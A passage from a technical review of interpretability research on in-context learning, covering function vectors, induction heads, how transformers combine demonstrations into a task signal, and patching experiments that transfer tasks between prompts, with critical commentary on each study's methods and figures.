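| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The combined vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks and beat the demonstrations on three. When asked for the capital of the last country in a list, the model did nearly twice as well with the combined vector as with ten examples. But the combined vector did poorly on plurals and past tenses, which the model gets almost entirely right from demonstrations. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from a list and transforming it are separate operations, which would explain why adding their vectors sometimes works.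 All eight tasks combine these two operations, so the results aren't evidence that tasks can be added in general.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Before function vectors, researchers usually explained in-context learning by induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and then "Marie" again, an induction head at the second "Marie" attends to "Curie" and makes it more probable as the next word. Researchers found that such heads appear in small models at about the time the models get better at using long contexts.

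Copying alone cannot explain how a model completes the capitals prompt. An induction head at the last arrow would attend to the words after the earlier arrows, "Paris" and "Tokyo", which are capitals of the wrong countries. Function-vector heads also attend to those words, so the two kinds of head can look alike. However, not all of the top function-vector heads in GPT-J show the induction pattern on text with repeated tokens.

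Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head for induction, they gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, r₁ ... r₅₀ r′₁ ... r′₅₀, and added up the attention that the head pays from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time:

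induction score = Σᵢ attention(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1. They used Todd and colleagues' effect measure for the function-vector score.

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2 percent for both function-vector score and induction score. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. The scores are still related, because in most models a typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranks about as high on the function-vector score.

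This correlation affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads by replacing their outputs with averages, accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations fell more than when they ablated random heads. This agrees with earlier studies that attributed in-context learning to induction heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads and ablated only the other induction heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as it did with random heads. When they instead spared the top induction heads and ablated function-vector heads, accuracy still fell substantially. The gap between the two kinds of head widened as models grew, while in the smallest model they mattered about equally.

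The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads, because their score already measures how much a head helps with in-context tasks, while the induction score measures only an attention pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by using 26 tasks to choose the heads and 19 others to test the ablations. I think the result for induction heads is more secure than the result for function-vector heads, because it comes from a comparison with random heads.

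Part of the disagreement with earlier work is about what to measure. Earlier studies often used the difference between a model's prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which shows how much a long context helps. On that measure, ablating induction heads hurt performance more than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. A model can evidently get better at predicting a long document without getting better at inferring a task from examples.

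Function-vector heads also appear later in training than induction heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads emerged at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

The researchers offer two explanations for why some heads lose their high induction scores as they become function-vector heads. Induction may be a stepping stone that these heads abandon once they learn a more effective mechanism. Alternatively, a function-vector head may combine induction with something else, so that its induction score falls as its attention becomes more varied. The researchers prefer the first explanation because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still harms performance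 a lot. But it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Accuracy from demonstrations also begins to rise when induction heads appear, well before function-vector heads do, so induction may support the early stage of in-context learning even if large trained models depend on it much less. The study did not test the stepping-stone explanation directly by removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still develop.

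### Other ways to choose the heads

Todd and colleagues give every chosen head a weight of one and every other head a weight of zero. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, learned the weights instead. Their method builds a separate vector for each layer ℓ from the average outputs of all the heads in that layer:

v(ℓ,t) = Σⱼ w(ℓ,j) · ā(ℓ,j)

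The model's own weights stay fixed. For each task, gradient descent adjusts only the numbers w(ℓ,j), 448 of them in GPT-J, to make the correct answer more probable on prompts with shuffled labels.

This method beat the standard function vector in 14 of 15 language tasks on queries without demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 35.2 to 53.5 percent for antonyms, from 23.4 to 53.5 for English to French, and from 29.3 to 66.4 for matching products with companies. Part of the improvement may come from training, since the method used 10,000 examples per task and 120,000 training steps, while a function vector requires only averages and a ranking.

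Saglam and colleagues found no meaningful pattern in the learned weights, which all lay between −3 and 3 and didn't pick out a few heads. Some heads may still contribute nothing, because the weights began as random draws from a standard normal distribution, nearly all of which fall in that range, and nothing in the training pushed the weights of useless heads towards zero. The method is good evidence that better vectors than the standard one exist, but it is a poor way to identify which heads the model uses.

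Saglam and colleagues also tested small transformers on regression problems, with prompts longer than any in training. Without added vectors, the models' predictions got worse at these lengths. Function vectors helped a little with linear regression, and the learned vectors restored most of the performance. The researchers take this as a sign that the learned vectors encode the task. But these prompts still contained all the examples, so the vectors may instead have improved how the model handles unfamiliar positions.

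In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) varied both which heads they used and how they added the heads' outputs back to the model. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and selected 20 heads in each. Their vectors come from instructions such as "Find the antonym" rather than demonstrations, so the numbers may not apply to tasks learned from demonstrations.

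Instead of testing heads one at a time, Pham and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the model's answer, dividing the credit among the components that produced it. A head scores highly if a lot of credit passes through its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". The researchers marked these words by hand. The method needs one forward and one backward pass per prompt, instead of one forward pass per head, and ran about 500 times faster on average. It also raised average accuracy in every model, by up to 19.4 percentage points.

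For the second change, Pham and colleagues stopped summing the heads' outputs and instead put each head's average output back at that head's own location. This beat the single summed vector in every model and with both ways of choosing heads, by up to 15.6 points. They attribute the gain to the model's knowledge being distributed. The summed vector is also at a disadvantage because it delivers the outputs of heads from many layers at a single layer, where the model would not normally receive them. Todd and colleagues defend the sum by arguing that neighbouring layers share a vector space, but not all the chosen heads are in neighbouring layers.

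The two ways of choosing heads gave mostly different sets, and the few heads they shared were all in the middle layers. Relevance propagation did better mainly when one set was chosen for all tasks. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, the older causal method did about as well. With a single set, only relevance propagation gave useful results for capitalisation and translation. A plausible explanation is that averaging effects over many tasks favours heads that help a little with most tasks over heads that a few tasks depend on. This can't be true everywhere, because Todd and colleagues' shared set of ten heads handled both kinds of task reasonably well in GPT-J.

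### A few heads, but which ones?

Function vectors show localisation in the sense that the average outputs of about 2 percent of the heads are enough to induce many tasks. In larger models, removing such heads lowers accuracy far more than removing random ones. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also found that most heads have causal scores close to zero, while a few have a measurable effect. But testing one head at a time misses heads that matter only in combination, or whose work another head can take over.

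Which heads carry the task also depends on what "carry" means. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compared the heads that have the largest causal effect and the heads whose activity stays most similar when the same concept appears in different prompt formats. The top 20 of each had almost no heads in common, although both kinds lie in similar layers. Inducing a task may therefore require different heads from recognising it.

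Even for one narrow behaviour, the set of heads that matter can change with the details of the prompt. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, filled prompts with two symbols in varying numbers and measured how the balance between them shifted a model's preference between two answer words. These prompts contain no demonstrations and have no correct answer, so the study is more about heads in general than in-context learning. In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, ablating a single head removed 91 percent of the effect when all copies of one symbol came first. When the other symbol came first, ablating 12 heads removed only 66 percent. The results also depended on the answer words: ablating heads chosen with "various" and "successful" removed 77 percent of the effect for "yes" and "no", but only 38 percent for "cat" and "dog".

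Some heads matter across quite different prompts. Li, Khargonekar and Shen chose eight heads using only symbols, then ablated them while the model judged which of two claims more written reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports. In a larger follow-up, they patched the heads chosen on symbols with average outputs from the written reports, not from the symbol prompts. The identity of the heads carried over, but their outputs depended on the prompt. Similarly, one set of heads yields a different function vector for each task. Finding the heads therefore doesn't give a researcher a fixed vector to look for or remove.

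The model never computes a function vector in a single run. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of this research averages over many prompts. Averaging removes differences between prompts in what the heads do, including how they weigh individual demonstrations. Summing the heads' averaged outputs then places at one layer what the model had written at several.

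## How separate examples are combined into one task signal

When a model completes "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", it cannot average over many prompts and must combine what "Paris" and "Tokyo" establish about the task in a single run. In the simplest arrangement, each demonstration would yield its own version of the task independently of the others, and the heads at the last arrow would collect these versions. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether this arrangement is enough. They found that it nearly is for some tasks, but that accuracy on others falls by about half.

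### Cutting the links between demonstrations

The test depends on how an attention head decides what to copy. For the token that reads, the head computes a query vector q, which has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt. For each token it can read from, it computes a key k and a value u. Up to a scaling constant, its output at position p is

output(p) = Σⱼ α(p,j) · u(j)

α(p,j) = exp(q(p) · k(j)) / Σₘ exp(q(p) · k(m))

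Query vectors and keys therefore determine where a head reads, and values determine what it copies.

Bakalova and colleagues treated the inputs, answers and separators of a prompt as nodes, and attention from one to another as links. In a prompt that pairs countries with capitals, with arrows as separators, they cut the link from "Paris" to the last arrow by replacing the keys and values at "Paris" that the arrow attends to. The replacements, made in every layer and head at once, came from a prompt of random words in the same layout. Every other token could still attend to "Paris" as usual. Because the random prompt has the same separators, the cut removes information about countries and capitals but leaves the signs that the prompt is a list of pairs.

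They first kept only three kinds of link: from each input to its own answer, from each answer to the final prompt token, and from the query to the final prompt token. "Tokyo" can then reflect Japan, but nothing about France or Paris. Next they restored links between demonstrations, one group at a time, and looked for a small set that brought back about 90 percent of the model's accuracy. These are the results for Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google, with ten demonstrations:

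| Task | Full model | Demonstrations kept separate | Chosen set of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Copy a word | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Capitalise a word | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Person to sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Copying needs no links between demonstrations. Capitalisation needs links from each answer to all later answers, and the other three tasks have links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring answers. Each score comes from 100 queries, so the one-point gain for past tenses can't be distinguished from chance, but the gains for capitals and capitalisation are much too large to be chance.

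The researchers chose the links by their accuracy in this same model, so the figures in the last column are slightly inflated. The 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2 are a fairer test because the researchers reused the same links there. With ten demonstrations, the links still recovered at least 90 percent of the full models' accuracy. Their importance varied with model size. With the demonstrations kept separate, the larger models scored 0.78 and 0.80 on capitals, not far below their full accuracy of about 0.90, but only 0.16 and 0.34 on capitalisation.

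Bakalova and colleagues then pruned the circuit down to individual heads, using gradients to estimate how much each one matters. Links between demonstrations are mostly in the lower half of the network, and most links to the final prompt token are in the middle and upper layers. So information first moves from earlier demonstrations to later ones, and later layers then gather the results at the final token. Most of the function-vector heads are part of this second step.

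Small transformers trained on linear regression also do better with both steps. Bakalova and colleagues trained some without links between demonstrations, and the shallow ones did much worse than ordinary transformers. Allowing links only between the answers closed most of the gap.

### What travels along each link

Cutting a link shows that the model depends on information from it, but not which information. Bakalova and colleagues tested this by replacing the activity in individual links with activity from prompts that differed in one respect. When the link from the answers to the final prompt token carried activity from other correct country-capital pairs, the model maintained its accuracy. When the activity came from pairs such as "France → London" and "Canada → Beijing", which match countries with the wrong capitals, the model failed on four of the five tasks. For those four tasks, the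 answer positions pass on the rule, and the particular words make no measurable difference.

The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where accuracy stayed above 90 percent of its usual level. Pairing a person with a sport, even the wrong one, is apparently enough to identify that task. This could explain some of the robustness to random labels that Min and colleagues found, and it gives a reason to expect that robustness on only some tasks.

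The links between demonstrations carry less information. In the capitals task, accuracy held when the earlier inputs were any countries and the earlier answers any cities in the answer set, and fell only when they were other kinds of word. The link from "Paris" to "Tokyo" seems to carry little more than the fact that the answers are capital cities. In capitalisation with three demonstrations, these links also carried part of the rule. Accuracy was 89 percent with the links intact, 81 percent when they carried only the right kind of answer and 56 percent when they carried random words. Many of the errors were unchanged copies of the query, as one would expect if "cat → Cat" is hard to distinguish from copying without other capitalised answers.

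### One vector for each demonstration

Information about the task thus arrives at the final prompt token from several answers. Wang and colleagues asked how it combines there. They defined a function vector for each individual prompt, as the sum of what the function-vector heads write at the final prompt token. Then they ran the prompt again with a mask that let this token attend only to demonstration i and the query. The same heads now produce a vector vᵢ that reflects that demonstration. With one such vector for each of n demonstrations, they fitted

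v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + ... + wₙvₙ

by choosing the weights that minimise the squared error over a whole batch of prompts. The weights belong to positions: the second demonstration gets the same w₂ in every prompt, whatever it says.

The fit was close in Gemma-2 2B, with a mean cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way) of at least 0.925 and a mean R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.875. Both minimums held in the intact model and when Wang and colleagues blocked all attention between demonstrations.

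A single set of weights could easily have failed to fit a hundred different prompts, even though a head's output is already a weighted sum. The weights α in that sum depend on everything the head can attend to, so hiding two demonstrations changes how much attention the third receives. The query and key vectors are also computed through many nonlinear layers.

In control experiments, Wang and colleagues scrambled the directions of the vᵢ, and the fit fell to nearly zero. When they instead used the vᵢ from a different prompt for the same task, the cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85 and R² 0.70 to 0.80. So most of the fit comes from a direction that all prompts for a task share, and the particular demonstrations account for the rest. This supports using averaged function vectors, which keep only the shared part, but it makes an R² of 0.875 weaker evidence about individual examples.

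The rebuilt vector could fit the original closely without having the same effect, so Wang and colleagues tested it by adding it to prompts without demonstrations. With three and five demonstrations, it recovered most of the accuracy that the original vector gave. With 20 demonstrations, which they tried on two tasks in two Gemma models, the fit was looser (R² between 0.69 and 0.90), but the rebuilt vector still gave 0.82 to 1.12 times the original's accuracy. These ratios compare each vector at its best layer and strength.

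### Clear and ambiguous examples

The weights in the sum differ between demonstrations. On the capitals task with five demonstrations and no attention between them, the weights rise steadily from 0.16 for the first to 0.31 for the last, which is about twice as large. In the intact model, the second demonstration gets the largest weight, 0.36. Giving recent demonstrations more weight makes little difference if they all show the same thing, but it could do harm if some are more informative than others.

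Some English verbs have the same present and past tense, so a demonstration such as "put → put" fits both a past-tense task and a copying task. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts in which seven of ten demonstrations were ambiguous in this way, and Gemma-2 2B still answered 95 percent of queries correctly. A reduced circuit that kept the demonstrations separate was 56 percent accurate on these prompts, compared with 93 percent on ordinary past-tense prompts, and its wrong answers were mostly copies of the query verb. Adding links between neighbouring demonstrations raised accuracy to 68 percent, and a larger set of links, including some through the separators, raised it to 90 percent.

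Attention between demonstrations could help here in two ways. "Put → put" might receive information from "make → made" that the task is the past tense. Or "make → made" might change because ambiguous examples surround it, so that it has more influence. To test which explanation holds, Bakalova and colleagues replaced what the final prompt token reads from one group of examples with activity from prompts that contained only one kind. Replacing the ambiguous examples did no harm, but replacing the clear examples with ones from entirely clear prompts reduced accuracy from 0.90 to 0.46. A clear example evidently works much better when it has been processed alongside ambiguous ones, which supports the second explanation.

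Bakalova and colleagues replaced keys and values together, so their result doesn't show whether the clear example attracts more attention or passes on a stronger signal. Wang and colleagues separated these two effects. They used five ambiguous tasks involving past tenses, capitalisation, and translations in which some words don't change or would also fit another language. The tasks had about two ambiguous examples for every clear one.

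Even when demonstrations could not attend to each other, the function-vector heads favoured clear examples on these tasks, though sometimes only slightly. In past-tense prompts with three clear examples out of ten, the clear ones received 32 percent of the attention that went to demonstrations, where an equal share would be 30 percent. In the intact model they received 61 percent. The fitted weights also shifted toward the clear examples in the intact model. When the second and fourth of five examples were clear, its weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01.

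A small case shows what this does to the sum. The numbers are invented, and each vector has only two components, one for "past tense" and one for "copy":

| Demonstration | Its vector (past tense, copy) | Weight without attention between examples | Weight with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| put → put | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| make → made | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| let → let | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.45 | 0.20 |
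| Weighted sum | | (0.44, 0.56) | (0.72, 0.28) |

Given the query "sing", the first sum slightly favours "sing" and the second clearly favours "sang". Only the weights differ between the two sums, and the demonstrations' vectors are the same. Changing a vector could also have reversed the outcome. If the weights stayed at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 and the vector for "make → made" became (1.3, −0.3), the sum would be (0.53, 0.47).

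### Where the heads read and what they copy

To find out which of these happens, Wang and colleagues ran the model with and without attention between demonstrations and then mixed the two runs. They could take the query vectors and keys from one run and the values from the other, which gives four combinations. Let F(r, c) be the accuracy that the resulting function vector gives on prompts without demonstrations, where r is 1 if the routing (query vectors and keys) comes from the intact run and c is 1 if the content (values) does. The contribution of routing is its average effect over both kinds of content:

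φ_routing = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

The formula for content is the same, with the roles of routing and content swapped, and the two contributions add up to the total gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that F(0,0) = 0.40, F(1,0) = 0.70, F(0,1) = 0.45 and F(1,1) = 0.80. Routing then contributes 0.325 and content 0.075 to the total gain of 0.40.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested six models from the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 families in 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, prompt length and order. Routing contributed at least 5 percentage points in 146 combinations. Content contributed that much in 56, nearly always together with routing. On ordinary tasks, neither contributed 5 points in 48 of 90 cases. The function vector from an unambiguous prompt is often about as good when the demonstrations never exchange information.

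Wang and colleagues' effect appears when examples differ in how well they identify the task. When they swapped the keys of ambiguous and clear examples, the preference for clear ones disappeared. Bakalova and colleagues also replaced either the keys or the query vectors in the gathering step, using those from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy hardly changed on any of their five ordinary tasks. Both results can be true because a key from one clear country–capital pair looks much like a key from another, so a swap between them should do little.

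Both results suggest that, on these language tasks, how well a demonstration identifies the task matters more than how closely its input resembles the query. This counts against a common picture in theoretical work, including the usual models of linear regression, in which the demonstrations with inputs most like the query get the most attention. The query still matters. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing it mainly reduced total attention to the demonstrations, while replacing the demonstrations changed which of them the heads attended to most. The pattern was reversed for capitalisation.

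### Local task vectors at the answers

If each answer position holds a version of the task before they are combined at the final token, it should be possible to move those versions to another prompt. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tests this. It calls the residual-stream vector at a demonstration's answer a local task vector, and the usual task vector a global one. It compares knowledge tasks, such as naming capitals, where the model learned the mapping in training, with categorisation tasks, where the prompt defines an arbitrary boundary. In one categorisation task, for example, strings of more than five characters are labelled 1 and shorter ones 0.

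One demonstration nearly identifies a knowledge task such as naming capitals, but in the string task, an example like "cat is 0" gives very little information about where the boundary lies. When the researchers erased answers from the prompt by setting the vectors at their positions to zero, the model kept naming capitals until they had erased every answer. On the string task, accuracy fell gradually with each erased answer. So the answers carry redundant information about the capitals task, while each answer in the string task holds part of the evidence.

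For the transfer test, the researchers copied local vectors into a prompt with other demonstrations and random labels, and the global vector into a prompt with none. Local vectors worked best at about layers 6 to 10 of LLaMA-7B, global ones at layers 12 to 15, in keeping with the two steps in Gemma. The scores below use vectors from a single prompt, except in the column for averages:

| Model and task | Real demonstrations | Global vector | Global vector, averaged over prompts | Local vectors |
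|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, capitals | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-7B, antonyms | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-7B, random strings | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random strings | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA-7B, points above or below a line | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Vicuna-7B, points above or below a line | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

One global vector works for capitals, but several local vectors usually do better on categories. Their advantage is often small, and random guessing would score 50 percent on the category tasks. The global vector sometimes does better. In Vicuna-7B, for example, the averaged global vector scores far above the local vectors on the last task, and even above real demonstrations.

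The comparison is also uneven because local vectors go into a prompt that already contains the format and the labels 0 and 1, whereas the global vector goes into a prompt with neither. Any output other than 0 or 1 counts as an error, and the researchers report that failed global patches often led to such outputs. Part of the local vectors' advantage may therefore come from the surrounding prompt. Placing a global vector in the same prompt with random labels would have been a better comparison.

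The erasure result doesn't have this problem, and it is the stronger evidence that the information used for categorisation is spread over the demonstrations. That information must still reach the final prompt token. It may arrive there as a classification of the current string rather than a rule that applies to other strings, in which case moving that token's vector to a new query would fail.

The local vectors aren't simply copies of the demonstrations. At the answer positions, removing the directions that best encode a string's length reduced accuracy in early layers but had almost no effect from about layer 13 on. The later layers apparently no longer depend on the exact length.

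These local vectors differ from Wang and colleagues' vᵢ. Selected heads write the vᵢ at the final prompt token, where they can be summed effectively, whereas local vectors are the whole residual stream at other positions. In LLaMA-7B, averaging the local vectors within a prompt and putting the average at every answer reduced accuracy on capitals to zero, although each answer seems to carry that task. Such an average mixes activity from different positions and words, so being able to sum the vᵢ at the final token doesn't mean vectors can be added elsewhere.

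### Prompts that mix tasks

A sum should also be able to hold more than one task. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, reported something like this before anyone decomposed function vectors into examples. They gave GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B prompts that mixed 20 demonstrations of each of three or four tasks in random order. For example, a country's name could be followed by its capital, its continent or the name in uppercase. In every mixture, all three models gave noticeable probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks.

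The share of probability each task received didn't match the mixture well. In one prompt with equal numbers of examples of sums in digits and in each of three languages, the four correct answers had probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11. Some tasks, such as giving the last letter of a word, received almost no probability. A small transformer that Xiong and colleagues trained on one task per prompt matched the mixture more closely. It learned to retrieve a character from a fixed place in a string, and when half the demonstrations used the second character and half used the sixth, it gave each about half of the probability. So a model can divide its output between tasks without having trained on mixed prompts.

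In Llama-3 8B, the task vectors of mixed prompts lay between those of the single tasks, roughly in proportion to the mixture. This is a view along two axes chosen to separate the tasks, so it leaves out most of the vector. As a stronger test, Xiong and colleagues blended two task vectors and patched in the result:

V(λ) = λ · V₁ + (1 − λ) · V₂

The model again gave probability to both answers, but it gave more to irrelevant words than it did with real mixed demonstrations, and each answer's share followed λ less closely. Blending therefore explains only part of the effect. Wang and colleagues' sum plausibly explains how mixed vectors arise, since demonstrations of two tasks would each add their own term. However, it covers only the function-vector heads, not what later layers do with a mixture. When an answer has several tokens, the mixture tends not to last, because the model usually continues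 with one task after the first token.

A single vector seems able to hold many tasks. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) trained one vector to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct perform up to nine tasks, with no measurable loss of accuracy as the number of tasks grew. The prompt gave the number of the task to perform, so the vector did not have to specify which one. This vector was produced by optimisation, and nothing suggests that demonstrations would produce one like it.

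### One wrong demonstration

When seven demonstrations show one rule and an eighth breaks it, the prompt has a single right answer, unlike a mixed prompt, and a sum with sensible weights should let the majority win. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that the majority often doesn't win. In their main task, the model has to infer a hidden arithmetic operator from worked examples. A second task pairs invented words with real concepts. Neither is possible above chance without demonstrations. Across four Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 on the operator task. The damage persisted with eight demonstrations and depended on the corrupted one's position.

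When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one on the operator task, the wrong answer matched the corrupted operator 81 percent of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71 percent of the time in Llama-3.2-3B.

Giving more weight to clear examples does not protect against one that conflicts with the others. "Put → put" is vague, but a worked example that uses multiplication where the others use addition can still identify its operator clearly, so a head that favours informative demonstrations would not filter it out. Unequal weights by position would also let one demonstration count for much more than an eighth of the total. Jiao and colleagues' finding that position matters fits this account, but they did not decompose function vectors, so the link to the weighted sum is an inference.

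Probes found both the correct operator and the corrupted one in the early and middle layers. When prompts asked for the operator itself, the logit lens showed no appreciable probability for either until late in the network. In the last layer shown, one corrupted demonstration lowered the correct operator's probability from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the corrupted operator's from zero to 0.22. The model thus represents the minority rule through many layers before it settles on an answer.

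Jiao and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, attends strongly to particular positions, and its output changes a lot when the demonstration there is corrupt. Another group, in late layers, shifts its support from the correct operator to the corrupted one. Switching off five to ten heads from either group improved accuracy under corruption, while switching off random heads lowered it. The best result was a relative gain of 11 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, but in Qwen3-4B no choice of heads produced a gain of even 2 percent. Corrupting a single demonstration can lower accuracy by as much as 58 points, so these heads explain only a small part of the problem.

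In the short mapping tasks that Wang and colleagues studied, each demonstration contributes evidence about the task, and this evidence is summed at the final prompt token. A researcher can change one term of the sum by changing one demonstration, or replace the whole sum by replacing the vector at the final token. It remains unclear how many answer positions in the demonstrations a researcher would have to change to get the same effect as replacing that vector.

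## Replacing the task at one position and at many

Cheng and Zhang tested whether they could switch a model to another task by replacing its activity at the demonstrations. They replaced the activity at one token, at one whole demonstration or at all five demonstrations. The model switched only when they replaced the activity at all five, and only for a few pairs of tasks. They conclude that task identity is distributed over the demonstrations and consists of output formats rather than abstract rules.

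The work is a May 2026 preprint on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The 2026 site of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, lists Cheng and Zhang's paper, which suggests some peer review, though the site lists both main-conference and workshop papers. No independent replication seems to exist yet.

### One token, one demonstration, all five

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and eight tasks: writing a word in upper case, repeating it, giving its first letter, counting its letters, giving its antonym, labeling its sentiment, doubling a number, and continuing a pattern such as "A B A B A". Each prompt had five demonstrations in the form "In: cat Out: CAT", and the model normally got 96 to 100 percent of answers right.

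For each patch, Cheng and Zhang averaged the activity at a position over ten prompts for one task, the source, and put the average into a prompt for another task, the target. Suppose the source task is to write a word in upper case, the target task is to write it twice, and the query is "cat". An answer of "CAT" counts as transfer, while "cat cat" means the model kept the target task.

Cheng and Zhang's probe identified the task with perfect accuracy at the last token of the last demonstration by layer 4. At the first token of the query, its accuracy began at 12.5 percent, which is chance for eight tasks, and peaked at 83 percent at layer 12. Patching either token gave 0 percent transfer at every layer.

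Larger patches gave very different results for upper case into repetition, at layer 8:

| Activity replaced | Transfer |
|---|---|
| All tokens of all five demonstrations | 96% |
| Output parts of all five | 94% |
| Input parts of all five | 0% |
| The whole last demonstration | 0% |

The 96 and 94 percent come from 50 tests each, and their margins of error overlap. The input words therefore add little or nothing to what the outputs carry. In ten tests per model, the same pair transferred 90 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 60 percent in Llama-3.2-1B and 40 percent in Gemma-2-2B. With so few tests, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 40 percent figure runs from about 17 to 69 percent.

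"Output parts" seems to include more than the answers. The paper's appendix defines them as everything in "Output: Y" and counts about 19 positions for five demonstrations. Upper-case answers average 1.8 tokens, so the total fits if each demonstration also contributes two tokens for the marker "Out:". The model predicts each demonstration's answer from that marker, just as it predicts the answer to the query from the final prompt token. The 94 percent result therefore doesn't show that the answer words alone carry the task.

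### Seven pairs out of 56

Transfer reached 50 percent for only seven of the 56 ordered pairs. These are the results with all demonstration tokens replaced at layer 8, from ten tests per pair:

| Source task | Target task | Transfer | Example of a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper case | Repeat | 90% | cat → CAT |
| Upper case | Count letters | 80% | cat → CAT |
| Upper case | Double a number | 100% | 5 → 5 |
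| Repeat | Count letters | 100% | cat → cat cat |
| Repeat | Double a number | 50% | 5 → 5 5 |
| Count letters | Upper case | 100% | cat → 3 |
| Count letters | Repeat | 50% | cat → 3 |

Patching the upper-case task into a doubling prompt provides almost no evidence that the task was replaced. A number in upper case is the same number, so a patch that only stopped the model from doubling could score 100 percent if the model then copied its input. Patching letter counting into an upper-case prompt provides much better evidence, because a model that had only been disrupted would be unlikely to give the right count by chance.

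Many of the zeros are just as uninformative. Doubling has no correct answer for "cat", so all seven pairs with doubling as the source had to fail. Cheng and Zhang noticed that upper case transfers into doubling, but doubling doesn't transfer into upper case. They suggest, in what they call a post hoc explanation, that a general template can fit into a narrower one but not the reverse. A simpler explanation is that doubling has no correct answer for inputs like "cat".

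Pattern completion isn't defined on single words or numbers either. The paper reports 30 percent transfer from it into both the first-letter and the antonym task, but gives no rule for the correct continuation of "hot". Together, doubling and pattern completion account for 14 of the 56 pairs.

Transferring the sentiment task into antonym prompts is a fairer test of tasks that depend on meaning, because many adjectives are clearly positive or negative. The transfer worked in only 6 percent of 50 tests, so tasks that don't apply to the input words can't explain all the failures.

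The paper gives an average transfer rate of 16.7 percent over all pairs, but its full matrix averages 12.3 percent. The 16.7 percent figure is for output parts only, which the paper describes as slightly worse than the condition in the matrix. Leaving out the 14 undefined pairs would raise the matrix's average to 15 percent. A separate count of pairs by transfer rate adds up to 57 instead of 56. Some of the rates by layer, such as 15 and 18 percent, are impossible with the ten tests that the paper reports at those layers. These discrepancies wouldn't reverse the contrast between one position and many, but they mean that the smaller differences are not very reliable.

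A patch can also affect the output even when the transfer fails. When all demonstration tokens were replaced, the model kept doing the target task in 45 percent of the failures. In the rest, it produced a partial transfer, the wrong format or nonsense.

### Redundant copies and irreplaceable parts

Cheng and Zhang describe the encoding in two conflicting ways. They write that redundancy is low and each output position contributes necessary information, but also that the encoding is fault-tolerant, because noise at a single demonstration position does no harm.

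Suppose that each of five demonstrations produces a representation of the task "repeat the word", and that the model performs whichever task most of these representations encode. Replacing one of them with a representation of "upper case" leaves four that encode repetition, so the patch fails even if the new representation specifies its task completely. Erasing one also leaves four, so the model still repeats the word.

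Now suppose each demonstration holds one digit of a five-digit code, and the model needs the whole code to do the task. Replacing one digit again fails to transfer the other task, because four digits of its code are missing, but this time the model also fails at the original task, because one digit of that code is missing.

So zero transfer can't distinguish redundant copies from irreplaceable parts, but accuracy on the original task after the replacement can. At layer 14, replacing the activation at the last demonstration token with the other task's average left that accuracy at 95 percent, and replacing it with zeros or random numbers left it at 100 percent. Noise at this position had no effect at any layer. These results favour redundancy, at least for the last token of the last demonstration. Cheng and Zhang extend the conclusion to every individual demonstration position, but they report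 noise results only for this one.

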